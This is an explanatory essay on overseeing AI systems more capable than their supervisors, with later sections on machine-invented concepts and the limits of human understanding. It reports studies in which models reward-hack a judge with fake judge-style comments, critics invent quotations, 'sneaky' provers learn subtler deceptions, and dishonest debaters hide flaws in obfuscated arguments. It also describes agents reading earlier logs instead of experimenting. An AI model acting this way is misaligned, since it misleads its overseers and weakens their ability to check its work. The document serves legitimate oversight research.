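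An explicit theory can still fail on new cases. For example, the degree-nine polynomial through ten measurements is an explicit formula, but it is often far off just beyond the last point. A theory with ten thousand equations might also be flexible enough to fit the existing data and still be wrong, so it would need to make correct predictions about conditions that nobody had tried. Those predictions would have to be about something physicists can measure, such as a temperature or the position of a spot on a screen.

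## What if neither a proof checker nor an experiment can settle the claim?

Suppose a government asks an AI system which of two pension policies will be better for the country in fifty years, and the system recommends the first. Nobody can wait fifty years to find out, and even then people would see the results of only one policy. A proof checker such as Lean can't settle the question either, because "better" depends on how much weight to give the poor, the old and people not yet born. Claims in ethics are even harder to check. If a system argues that parents have no special duty to their own children, no measurement could ever show whether the argument is sound.

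People can check parts of such claims. A program can confirm the arithmetic in the pension forecast, and statisticians can compare next year's birth rate with the predicted one. How the parts fit together is still a matter of judgement, and a much more capable system might be right about that when people are wrong.

### Why a convincing explanation is weak evidence

The government could ask the system to explain its recommendation, but a system that argues very well may be able to make a convincing case for either policy. Suppose it answers 200 questions, half of them correctly, and people find its explanations convincing for 95 of the 100 correct answers and 90 of the 100 incorrect ones. Of the 185 convincing explanations, 95, or 51%, support a correct answer. For a less persuasive system that convinces people of 70 correct answers and 20 incorrect ones, the share is 78%. So the better a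 system is at defending false answers, the weaker its convincing explanations are as evidence.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a study in which a single AI adviser argued for one answer to a question and a judge then chose an answer. When the researchers used stronger models as advisers, the judges agreed with them more often and became less accurate.

An honest system's recommendation may be very good evidence. But people should trust it because of the system's honesty or record, not because its explanation sounds right. Forecasters already trust hurricane models they can't explain because of the models' record. No current system has a record of fifty-year forecasts, though, and nobody can score a system's ethical judgments without already knowing the right answers.

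Researchers use "scalable oversight" to mean methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Several are designed to give true answers an advantage that a persuasive system can't easily remove.

### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a less capable judge, either a person or a weaker AI, decides which is right. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with a large change to a computer program. One system writes the change. The other looks for faults and claims that a function gives the wrong result for a certain input. The first system traces the function step by step, and the second disputes a step that relies on a library of existing code. Eventually they disagree only about which version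 of the library is in use, which a person can look up without understanding the rest of the program.

If an argument has a million steps and each round of debate halves the part in dispute, 20 rounds are enough to reach a single step. The judge only has to understand that step, as long as the honest debater always knows which half contains the mistake.

The idea has a precise counterpart in complexity theory. A judge can find out whether the player to move in a game of Hex can force a win by watching two perfect players finish the game. The judge needs to know the rules but not the strategy. Irving and colleagues showed that a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE by watching a debate between two debaters with unlimited computing power. An interactive proof with one prover reaches the same class, but its judge relies on random challenges instead of an opponent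 who looks for mistakes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the judge needs to inspect very little of the debate transcript.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe an extra rule that extends the result to NEXP, the class of problems that a judge can settle with two separate provers. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the organizers save a copy of that debater. The opponent can later question the copy, which has no record of the debate after that point, and point out any contradictions.

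### A flaw that neither side can find

Real AI systems have limited computing power, which matters a great deal for debate. Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find, which they call the obfuscated arguments problem.

For example, a calculation can show that a number is not prime without revealing its factors. When p is a prime larger than 2, dividing 2^(p − 1) by p always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^8050 by 8051 leaves 2,274, so 8051 is not prime. A computer can run a similar test on a 600-digit number almost at once. But if the number is the product of two large, well-chosen primes, no publicly known method can find those primes in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

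Suppose two debaters both know from such a test that a 600-digit number is not prime, and the dishonest one claims that it is. The dishonest debater divides the numbers from 2 up to the number's square root into a million intervals and claims, for each one, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which, because narrowing down the location of the factor is as hard as finding it. If the honest debater challenges a claim at random, it will almost certainly be true, and the dishonest debater will win.

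The honest debater can protest that there must be a flaw somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. The two cases sound similar to the judge, and if a long argument has only one flaw, a few random spot checks will almost certainly miss it.

Barnes and Christiano doubted that the prime number example would cause trouble in practice, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form. They worried more about the physics questions, which involved things like icebergs and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, they could construct a false argument for every question they were studying, with nothing to distinguish it from an honest one. Their method is to choose a plausible subclaim that has about an even chance of being true if the main answer is wrong, argue for it, and repeat. After enough repetitions, some of the subclaims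 are probably false, but even the person who made them up doesn't know which.

They also point out that experts are often right to be confident even when they can't give an argument a layperson could check. An economist might have learned from many countries' histories that a certain kind of pension policy tends to fail. In a debate, the economist would have to replace that experience with explicit steps, and might not be able to find the error in an opponent's steps.

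An earlier protocol, doubly-efficient debate, avoids the problem by making the debaters write out the whole argument. But according to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an argument made of steps that people can judge may be far too long for an AI to write, even if the AI's own version is short.

### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One system, the prover, defends an answer. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true:

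1. The prover answers the question and splits its argument into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim, and can also state how they are linked.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. The prover splits that subclaim into smaller ones, and they repeat the process until a person can judge what is left.

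If the prover named the direction of the estimator's error correctly, it gains points in proportion to the size of that error. If it named the wrong direction, it loses points. In the last round, the person's judgement determines the error. In earlier rounds, the error is measured by comparing the estimator's probabilities from one round with those from the next.

Suppose the prover makes ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator can answer that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. That answer gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true but the whole argument no chance of being right. If the prover picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 points nine times in ten and loses 0.9 points one time in ten. On average it gains nothing, so it no longer benefits from hiding the flaw.

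The theorem shows that an honest prover can earn at least a certain average score, whatever the estimator does. It also shows that for any prover, there is an estimator with comparable computing power that keeps the prover's average score close to that amount multiplied by the fraction of its answers that are correct. A prover that often answers incorrectly therefore earns less than an honest one could. If training brings both systems to the right kind of equilibrium, the prover will answer almost every question correctly.

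The first part requires that the honest prover can answer every subclaim in its own argument. It also requires that the argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. If 200 of 300 studies are favourable, at least 50 of those 200 would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. If each favourable study has a 1% chance of error, the chance of losing the majority is at most 4%, even if the errors tend to occur together.

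A proof that needs all of its 100 steps to be correct is much less stable. If exactly one step is wrong, and it is equally likely to be any of them, each step has only a 1% chance of error, but the proof certainly fails. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use the new protocol for the rest. But an argument about the next fifty years may also be unstable, for instance if it depends on dozens of separate forecasts all being right.

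The theorem shows that a suitable estimator exists, but not how to train one. The proof constructs the estimator using the true answers, so nobody could run that procedure in practice. The computation required also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. For ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion. The original main theorem was wrong because of a faulty definition of stability, which a July 2026 revision corrected.

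In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train a prover and an estimator on questions about long passages of text, but neither learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and in a sample transcript nearly all its probabilities were close to one half. The prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou don't regard this as a refutation of the theory. Their models had only one to eight billion parameters, tiny by 2026 standards, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether stronger systems could learn the game.

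### Do weaker judges reach truer verdicts?

Most experiments use simpler debates. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people and asked them about unfamiliar developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. In the basic version, each person chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

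Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who heard the debate, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% in a comparison group that heard only one AI adviser. The improvement from debate is unlikely to be chance. But guessing would give 50%, and with about a hundred people in each condition, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not raise accuracy further.

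AI judges had mixed results. Without prompted beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read the debates. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance. The small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, apparently because the debates led it to change many correct answers to wrong ones.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. The study tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model proposed an answer, a second copy of it criticized the answer, and the weaker model judged whether the answer was right. Hearing the critic as well as the proposer raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no real difference in the other two.

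In the three successful pairs, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, critic and judge were about equally good, and the judge often summarized the critic's objections without testing them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. But a judge who can't test any of the critic's points has only a second opinion to go on, and this may be the case for arguments in ethics.

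A less adversarial format than debate may suit the weakest judges. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to defeat each other. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average but worsened those of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. If both advisers make the same mistake, this format gives nobody a reason to expose it.

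The gap in ability between judge and debaters also matters. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) found that judges did better in debates as their general ability rose. Elasky and colleagues report that every method the study tested succeeded less often as the system being overseen became stronger. These experiments also don't rule out that two very capable debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

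### Training against a judge

Developers could also train a system on a judge's verdicts, which would give it many chances to learn what the judge gets wrong. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that training the debaters raised judges' accuracy by 4 percentage points. But those debates were about passages that the debaters could read and the judge could not, so part of the benefit may have come from well-chosen quotations.

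Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran a harder test with mathematics problems. They trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family, using a weaker model as the judge. The judge never saw the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure progress.

When the judge read only the solutions, the model learned to fool it by inserting comments that looked like the judge's own. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training. The judge's rewards kept rising while the model's accuracy fell from its peak of 72.6%. When the researchers also trained the same model to act as a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed there. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so the critic recovered about 45% of the difference between that and the 72.6% peak.

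Two percentage points is a small gain, but it's more important that accuracy did not collapse. In the pension case, the developers would have no correct answers to help them decide when to stop training.

The critic could fool the judge too. Without a word limit, it won on almost every problem by writing long critiques, so the researchers limited its critiques to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply helped in that case. Kenton and colleagues think that current models will learn to exploit the judge unless researchers restrict what the debaters can do.

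### Prover–verifier training

Another approach is to reward a model for solutions that a weaker system can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this at OpenAI with school arithmetic problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They first found that a model rewarded only for correct answers became accurate but wrote solutions that people struggled to check in limited time.

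They then trained a large model, the prover, together with a small one, the verifier. The prover earned rewards in its "helpful" role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that convinced it. Between rounds, the researchers trained the verifier on both kinds of solutions, so it learned to catch the errors that had fooled it.

Over the rounds, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful solutions, even though only the small model had checked solutions during training. The helpful prover ended up more accurate than the original model but less accurate than the model rewarded only for correct answers. Researchers call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids it by leaving the solver unchanged and training a second model to translate its solutions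 into a form that is easier to check. Accuracy did not drop and the solutions seemed more legible, but the researchers have not yet measured the improvement with human readers.

People also became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, because the sneaky prover learned to make subtler mistakes. The same training can therefore produce one model that explains more clearly and another that deceives more effectively. The researchers could tell the two apart because they knew the answer to every problem.

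Kirchner and colleagues also prove when the game has a suitable equilibrium. If the prover could be any function, one exists exactly when the verifier can accept all of the helpful prover's solutions, which are all correct, and reject every wrong one. Real language models don't meet the theorem's assumptions, and training isn't guaranteed to find the equilibrium.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

In all these methods, the reward depends at least partly on what the judge comes to believe. But an AI system may have information it never mentions. Barnes and Christiano want models that "honestly tell us everything they know". Researchers call the problem of getting a model to do this *eliciting latent knowledge*.

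Suppose the system recommending the pension policy has predicted internally that the policy will cause a banking crisis in forty years. Its developers train it to answer questions about its predictions and reward the answers they can confirm. The system could earn these rewards by reporting what it predicts, or by reporting what the developers would believe. The two strategies give the same answer to every question the developers can get right for themselves. They give different answers about the banking crisis, but the developers can't check which is honest, so they can't reward it.

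When the developers are mistaken about a training question, the second strategy even earns more reward. Barnes and Christiano similarly argue that without known answers, any system of rewards will probably favour what sounds plausible to the supervisors over what the model believes is best.

Kenton and colleagues found a small example of the gap between knowing something and getting a judge to accept it. In a separate experiment, they used the correct answers to train the critic. It learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong, but improved only slowly when its task was to convince the judge of the correct verdict.

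Debate could help if AI systems argue more persuasively for what they believe. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found some evidence of this on subjective questions. However, the judges were also AI systems, and the paper describes its method for measuring a model's beliefs as relatively weak. No theorem like the one for prover–estimator debate covers claims that neither a proof checker nor an experiment can settle.

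### Questions with no answer key

Theorems and experiments support debate and prover–verifier training, but neither kind of evidence extends to the pension policy. To measure accuracy, researchers need questions whose answers they already know. Even *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), whose participants held strong and differing beliefs about COVID-19, used 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find it much harder to distinguish sound reasoning from persuasion when a question has no objective answer.

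The theorems about debate assume that the judge gets the last, simplest step right. In the software example, somebody can look up the version of the library. In ethics, the last step may be an intuition that nearly everyone shares but that is wrong, as most people's views on slavery once were in many societies. Even an honest debate would then lead the judge to the wrong conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human errors among the problems that future protocols need to solve.

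Debate could still improve decisions about such questions by exposing a contradiction, a false statistic or a group of people the argument leaves out. Researchers could also test debate on past policies by training systems only on text from before 1975, having them debate the policies of that time, and comparing the judges' verdicts with what happened over the next fifty years. This would show whether debate helps with long forecasts, though nobody would know how policies that were never adopted would have turned out. A similar test in ethics would need moral questions that people have since answered correctly, and people would first have to agree on which questions those are.

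## Can a machine invent concepts, and could people learn them?

The judge of a debate can settle its last step only if the judge already understands the concepts used in that step. Likewise, a mathematician can check whether a formal statement matches what she meant only if she already understands the concepts in it. Most of what AI systems have found so far is stated in familiar terms, even when the argument behind it is long. If a machine formed its own concepts, people would have to learn them before they could even understand claims that used them.

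### Patching an old idea and forming a new one

In the 1880s most physicists thought that light travelled through a substance called the ether. If the Earth moves through the ether, light should take longer to go out and back along the direction of motion than across it. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for this difference in 1887 and did not find it. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects moving through it shrink in the direction of travel, which would hide the difference.

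Suppose the apparatus has two arms, each of which light could cross in one second if the apparatus were at rest, and it moves at 60% of the speed of light. Light would take 2.5 seconds to travel out and back along the arm perpendicular to the motion, and 3.125 seconds along the arm parallel to it. If the parallel arm shrinks to 80% of its length, that round trip also takes 2.5 seconds.

Einstein dropped the ether in 1905. He started from the principle that everyone measures the same speed of light, however they are moving, and concluded that people in relative motion must disagree about lengths and times. His theory gives the same shortening as Lorentz's. Einstein had formed a new idea while Lorentz had repaired an old one, but both made the same prediction for this experiment, so we can't tell from a correct prediction whether someone has formed a new idea.

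RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New* (2025) suggests that a new concept is one that makes a person say "I get it now" and then lets them build on it. That works for curved spacetime, but it could never detect a concept that people are unable to follow. These signs depend less on anyone's understanding:

- **It shortens many arguments.** Curved spacetime explains why a hammer and a feather fall together in a vacuum, why starlight bends near the Sun and why Mercury's orbit slowly turns. Without it, each needs its own explanation.
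- **It applies beyond its first use.** Physicists later used curved spacetime to explain black holes and the expansion of the universe, neither of which Einstein had set out to explain.
- **No brief definition in the old terms can replace it.** Someone might try "gravity pulls on light as well as on matter". But in Newton's theory that gives only half the bending astronomers measure.

None of these signs is enough alone, and a concept can have each of them to a greater or lesser degree, so we have to weigh them together. In algebra, a group is a collection of things with a way of combining them that obeys a few rules. That definition is short, yet groups have shortened arguments all over mathematics for two centuries. A computer could also name a random list of a million numbers. No brief definition could replace that name, but it would be useless. A program could look for the first sign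 by measuring how much longer a library of proofs becomes without a certain definition, much as Aryal did for lemmas.

### Move 37

People often cite a move in the board game Go as an example of an idea that came from a machine. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Players learned not to do this so far from the edge early in the game, because it lets the opponent secure territory between the stone and the edge. AlphaGo estimated the chance that a human expert would play there at about one in ten thousand. Some commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game.

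Lee later said that move 37 had convinced him AlphaGo was creative. Professionals came to admire the move and took up others that Go programs often played, such as invading a corner very early, which teachers used to discourage. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) treats move 37 as a prominent example of machine knowledge that people lacked.

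It is less clear that the move involved a new concept. Go players already had a name for this kind of move and a theory of its purpose. They learned that their rule about the fifth line had more exceptions than they thought, which was a valuable correction, but one they could state in existing terms.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues searched systematically for new chess concepts in AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, which learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. AlphaZero's network turns each position into thousands of numbers. The researchers define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a list of weights, one for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. For example, if a position's numbers are 2, 5 and 1, and the weights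 are 0, 1 and 0, the score is 5.

They found and selected concepts as follows:

1. They picked positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, of slightly different strength, preferred different moves. Such positions probably involve something the program learned late.
2. AlphaZero explores many continuations before it moves. For each position, a program compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with several worse ones. It looked for weights that scored the preferred one at least as high at every step, or at least as low if the plan was to avoid something. It also kept the weights small, so that most were zero and the concept stayed simple.
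3. The researchers tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero, which agreed with the finished one on less than a fifth of the relevant positions. This student trained on some examples and then faced others it had not seen. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce the concept more accurately than patterns from grandmasters' games. Another 27.1% of the remaining candidates failed.

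About 17 in a thousand candidates would survive these last two stages. The student network learned faster from examples of a concept than from random positions from AlphaZero's games, so the examples had something useful in common.

The human students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles from the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

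| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). They did better on eight of the thirteen concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward to attack a knight. Black drove it away by advancing a pawn, and the bishop retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour helped White because the advanced pawn left Black's king exposed. A few moves later, White could give up the queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop, together worth six, and still have the better position. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. In another puzzle from the same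 concept, White prepares to sacrifice a pawn beside its own king. The grandmaster called this plan "not natural". He went from solving none of the four puzzles on this concept to solving two.

The results are encouraging but weak. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small, because eight rises, three ties and two falls with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply at least 0.3. Even with that larger error, a gain of 0.85 would be unlikely to come from chance alone. But the study had no comparison group. As the researchers acknowledge, a grandmaster who has seen a dozen of AlphaZero's strange solutions might simply start looking for stranger moves. They tested for this in the student network by also training it on random AlphaZero positions. The obvious next experiment would be to make the same comparison with people.

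It is also hard to say what the grandmasters learned. The researchers describe the concept behind the queen sacrifice as using tactical threats for long-term aims, but admit it is not clear exactly what its two puzzles have in common. Each element is familiar to chess players, but the combination surprised them. The concept applies to new positions, and a champion can partly learn to use it, but nobody can define it. If understanding an idea means being able to explain, adapt and use it, the grandmaster could use this one to some extent but explain little of it.

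### Did the Riemann proof contain a new concept?

Before November 2026, many mathematicians expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to need a deep new idea. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Zador writes that Terence Tao said in March that such a problem would probably need a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected. In October Tao said on a podcast that the problem needed something beyond current AI, and guessed that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. The proof came five weeks later and, according to Zador, needed no new kind of mathematics as far as mathematicians can tell.

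Zador compares Claude's method to that of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching further ahead than any person could. Every theorem follows from the axioms, so finding a proof means searching a vast tree of possible arguments. An AI that has read the literature of every field can search more widely than any mathematician.

Zador used Claude to sort the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics, to see how widely each proof drew on them. The Riemann proof covered the most fields, 12, and had the highest share of links between steps in different fields, 29%. But the program assigned steps to fields mostly from the names of files and theorems, which can mislead in machine-written proofs, as Nielsen found with the step labelled "geometry". Five proofs are also too few to separate the effect of AI from the effect of the subject.

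Alpöge's account sounds quite different. Claude's suggestion to chain about √X theta lifts astonished him, but he said that in hindsight it could hardly have been anything else. A step can astonish the first person to see it and still follow naturally from ideas that were already available.

The evidence on the signs of a new concept is mixed. Alpöge wrote that the simpler setting he started from had already made one of the great related theorems very easy. That would count as shortening another argument, though he is judging his own work. Liu and Axiom have extended the method beyond its first use, but so far only to close relatives of the original problem. The method does worst on the last sign, because it can be described briefly in terms that specialists have used for decades: "Apply a theta lift about √X times, then estimate a determinant in two ways."

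On present evidence, the proof looks like a remarkable combination of known ideas. That fits the second half of what Tao said in March, since Alpöge and Claude more or less found a connection between areas that nobody had connected. Tao's October statement about what current AI could do was wrong. Mathematicians could still come to see a new concept in the proof, because they sometimes recognize a concept only after they have used a construction in many places and named it.

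Zador's comparison with Deep Blue also leaves out how concepts guide a search. A tree of possible arguments is far too large to search without some idea of where to look, which a good concept provides. Guessing the right length for the chain ruled out an enormous number of other attempts, whether a person or a machine made the guess.

The best claim that an AI has formed new concepts in mathematics concerns a smaller result, the disproof in May of Erdős's conjecture about unit distances. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) reports that the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan calls it genuine conceptual progress. He says the AI introduced some small new abstractions rather than relying on brute force, but that, unlike Einstein, it was still combining ideas from the existing literature.

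### Could a model that had read only old books discover relativity?

It is hard to tell how original Claude's ideas are, because Claude has read so much of what people have written. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed getting around this by training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (Asia Business Daily, *DeepMind CEO*). In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose testing whether AI can rediscover scientific breakthroughs more generally.

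张 reports a small-scale attempt to get a machine to invent concepts. The independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900, hoping it would produce quantum mechanics and relativity. When Hla described the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, the model once answered that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the modern idea that light comes in particles. It did not develop the idea, and most of its answers imitated the physics writing of the period without showing an understanding of how the phenomena were connected.

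Hla also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a lift. Someone in a closed lift cannot tell whether it is standing on the Earth or accelerating through empty space, so gravity and acceleration must be closely related. This was one of Einstein's main steps towards general relativity, so a model that started from it would have had much less to discover. Even a list of puzzling observations is a hint, because physics had many of them in 1900 and whoever writes the list today knows which ones mattered.

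*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes the largest attempt so far, a model called talkie trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931. Its developers used a filter to remove later text, but some got through, so the model had information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. If a model like this produced a theory from the 1930s, people would first have to rule out that the theory was in its training text.

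Levine and colleagues have not reported a scientific discovery by talkie. Their most interesting result is that talkie could write a few very short Python programs after seeing examples, even though programming did not exist in 1930. Given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. It applied the old idea of undoing an operation to something entirely new to it.

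We learn just as little from failures, because these models are so weak. *Chronologic* (2026), which measures how well language models represent the past, scores the conversational version of talkie at 22.6 for knowledge and Gemini 3.7 Flash at 98.2. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. The AI systems that made the discoveries of 2026 are far stronger. With current methods, there may not be enough text from before 1911 to run Hassabis's test fairly.

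Testing a model on simulated worlds avoids the shortage of old books. 张 reports that Mullainathan and his colleagues gave a model many imaginary planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something about the orbits, but it produced a different law of gravity for each system, and every one was wrong. A single law would have been shorter and covered systems the model had never seen. However, this was a specialized model of orbits, so its failure is weak evidence about systems that can reason at length and test their own guesses.

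ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, puts AI agents in simulated worlds whose hidden rules they have to work out by experiment. Nobody has written about these rules, so the agents can't remember the answer. In early runs, though, some agents found logs of previous attempts and tried to read those instead of experimenting.

In *LLMs can't jump*, Google DeepMind researcher Tom Zahavy (2026) argues that the obstacle is more basic. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Suppose a compass needle swings as a hiker passes a hill. Deduction uses the rule that iron moves compass needles, and the fact that the hill contains iron, to conclude that the needle will swing. Induction infers the rule from many swinging needles. Abduction starts with one unexpected swing and guesses that the hill contains iron. Einstein had very few observations that conflicted with Newton, so he could not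 have found general relativity by induction. He could not have deduced its starting assumptions either, because deduction needs assumptions to start from. Zahavy argues that a language model could have worked out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but is "structurally incapable" of the leap to them.

The argument is right that Einstein needed more than data and logic, but it is much less convincing about what language models can never do. The theorems of 2026 do not refute the argument, because a proof is a deduction from axioms that people had already chosen. But finding a proof involves guessing which construction might work before there is any way to deduce it, and Claude's guess about the chain of theta lifts looks a lot like abduction. Nobody has yet seen an AI make a correct guess of this kind about the basic laws of physics.

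### Concepts with no human counterpart

A machine might also use concepts it never states. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) proposes looking inside language models for "xeno-representations", distinctions that no human concept adequately captures. Researchers usually search a model for things they can already name, such as deception or the past tense, so they are unlikely to find anything else.

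Pierucci and colleagues think people could study such a distinction before they understood it. Researchers would locate a pattern of activity inside the model, record when it occurs, strengthen or suppress it, and see how the model's behaviour changes. They could then predict what the pattern does without knowing what it means. Schut and colleagues did part of this in chess, where they could find a concept and produce examples of it but could not put it into words.

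Pierucci and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that such concepts could exist. There are only as many finite descriptions as there are whole numbers. If a model's internal state could vary continuously, there would be a larger infinity of ways to divide its states into two groups, so most of these divisions would have no description. But the same reasoning applies to the possible positions of a pebble, so it does not show that a model has concepts. Real computers also have finitely many states, so every division has some description, even if it is extremely long. The argument shows only that such distinctions are possible in principle, and Pierucci and colleagues say that whether models use any is an empirical question.

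In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a chess network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, in its early layers with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which do more to make it play well, accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien representations". A simpler possible explanation is that deep layers have to choose a move, and the network may discard or rearrange information about the centre once it has used it.

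*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's network, although nobody had shown it a human game. It seems that any person or machine that gets good at chess will learn to recognize some of the same features of the board.

Even a distinction that people have no word for may be easy to learn. Russian has separate everyday words for light blue and dark blue, and an English speaker can learn the difference in a minute. Good evidence that people really lack a concept would be a pattern that reliably changes what a model does but that capable people still cannot recognize in new cases after long practice. The grandmaster experiment was not designed to find such a concept, because it removed any that another network could not learn from examples before people saw them. The grandmasters did get worse on two of the thirteen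 concepts, but they had seen only four examples of each, far too few to conclude that people can never learn those concepts.

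## Is there a limit to what people can understand?

Some concepts may be impossible for people to learn, however long they practise. Philosophers have argued about this for decades, and logicians have proved that some truths have no short explanation for anyone.

### Problems and mysteries

In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (2014), the linguist Noam Chomsky argues that it would be strange if human understanding had no limits. The genes that let people grow arms and legs also prevent them from growing wings. The mind depends on a biological organ too, so Chomsky expects that whatever makes it good at some kinds of thinking also rules out others. His example is a rat in a prime number maze, where it might have to turn right at the 2nd, 3rd, 5th and 7th junctions, and so on. The rat will never learn the rule, however long it trains, because it cannot form the concept of a prime.

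Chomsky calls questions that are within human abilities "problems" and those that are beyond them "mysteries". In *What Kind of Creatures Are We?*, he adds that people may also be unable to ask some of the right questions. A mystery for one species can be easy for another. For example, ants and bees navigate in ways that people can match only with instruments. Some other intelligence might likewise wonder why people can't answer questions it finds simple.

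Chomsky considers all this a truism. He is probably right that people can form only some of the possible ideas, but it doesn't follow that there are truths we can't understand, because the ideas we can't form might all be false or useless. The rat makes his conclusion more plausible, since there is a pattern that it misses. But a person in the same maze could write down the correct turns, show the list to a friend and look for a rule. The rat example shows that a mind can have limits of this kind, but it doesn't tell us where our own limits are.

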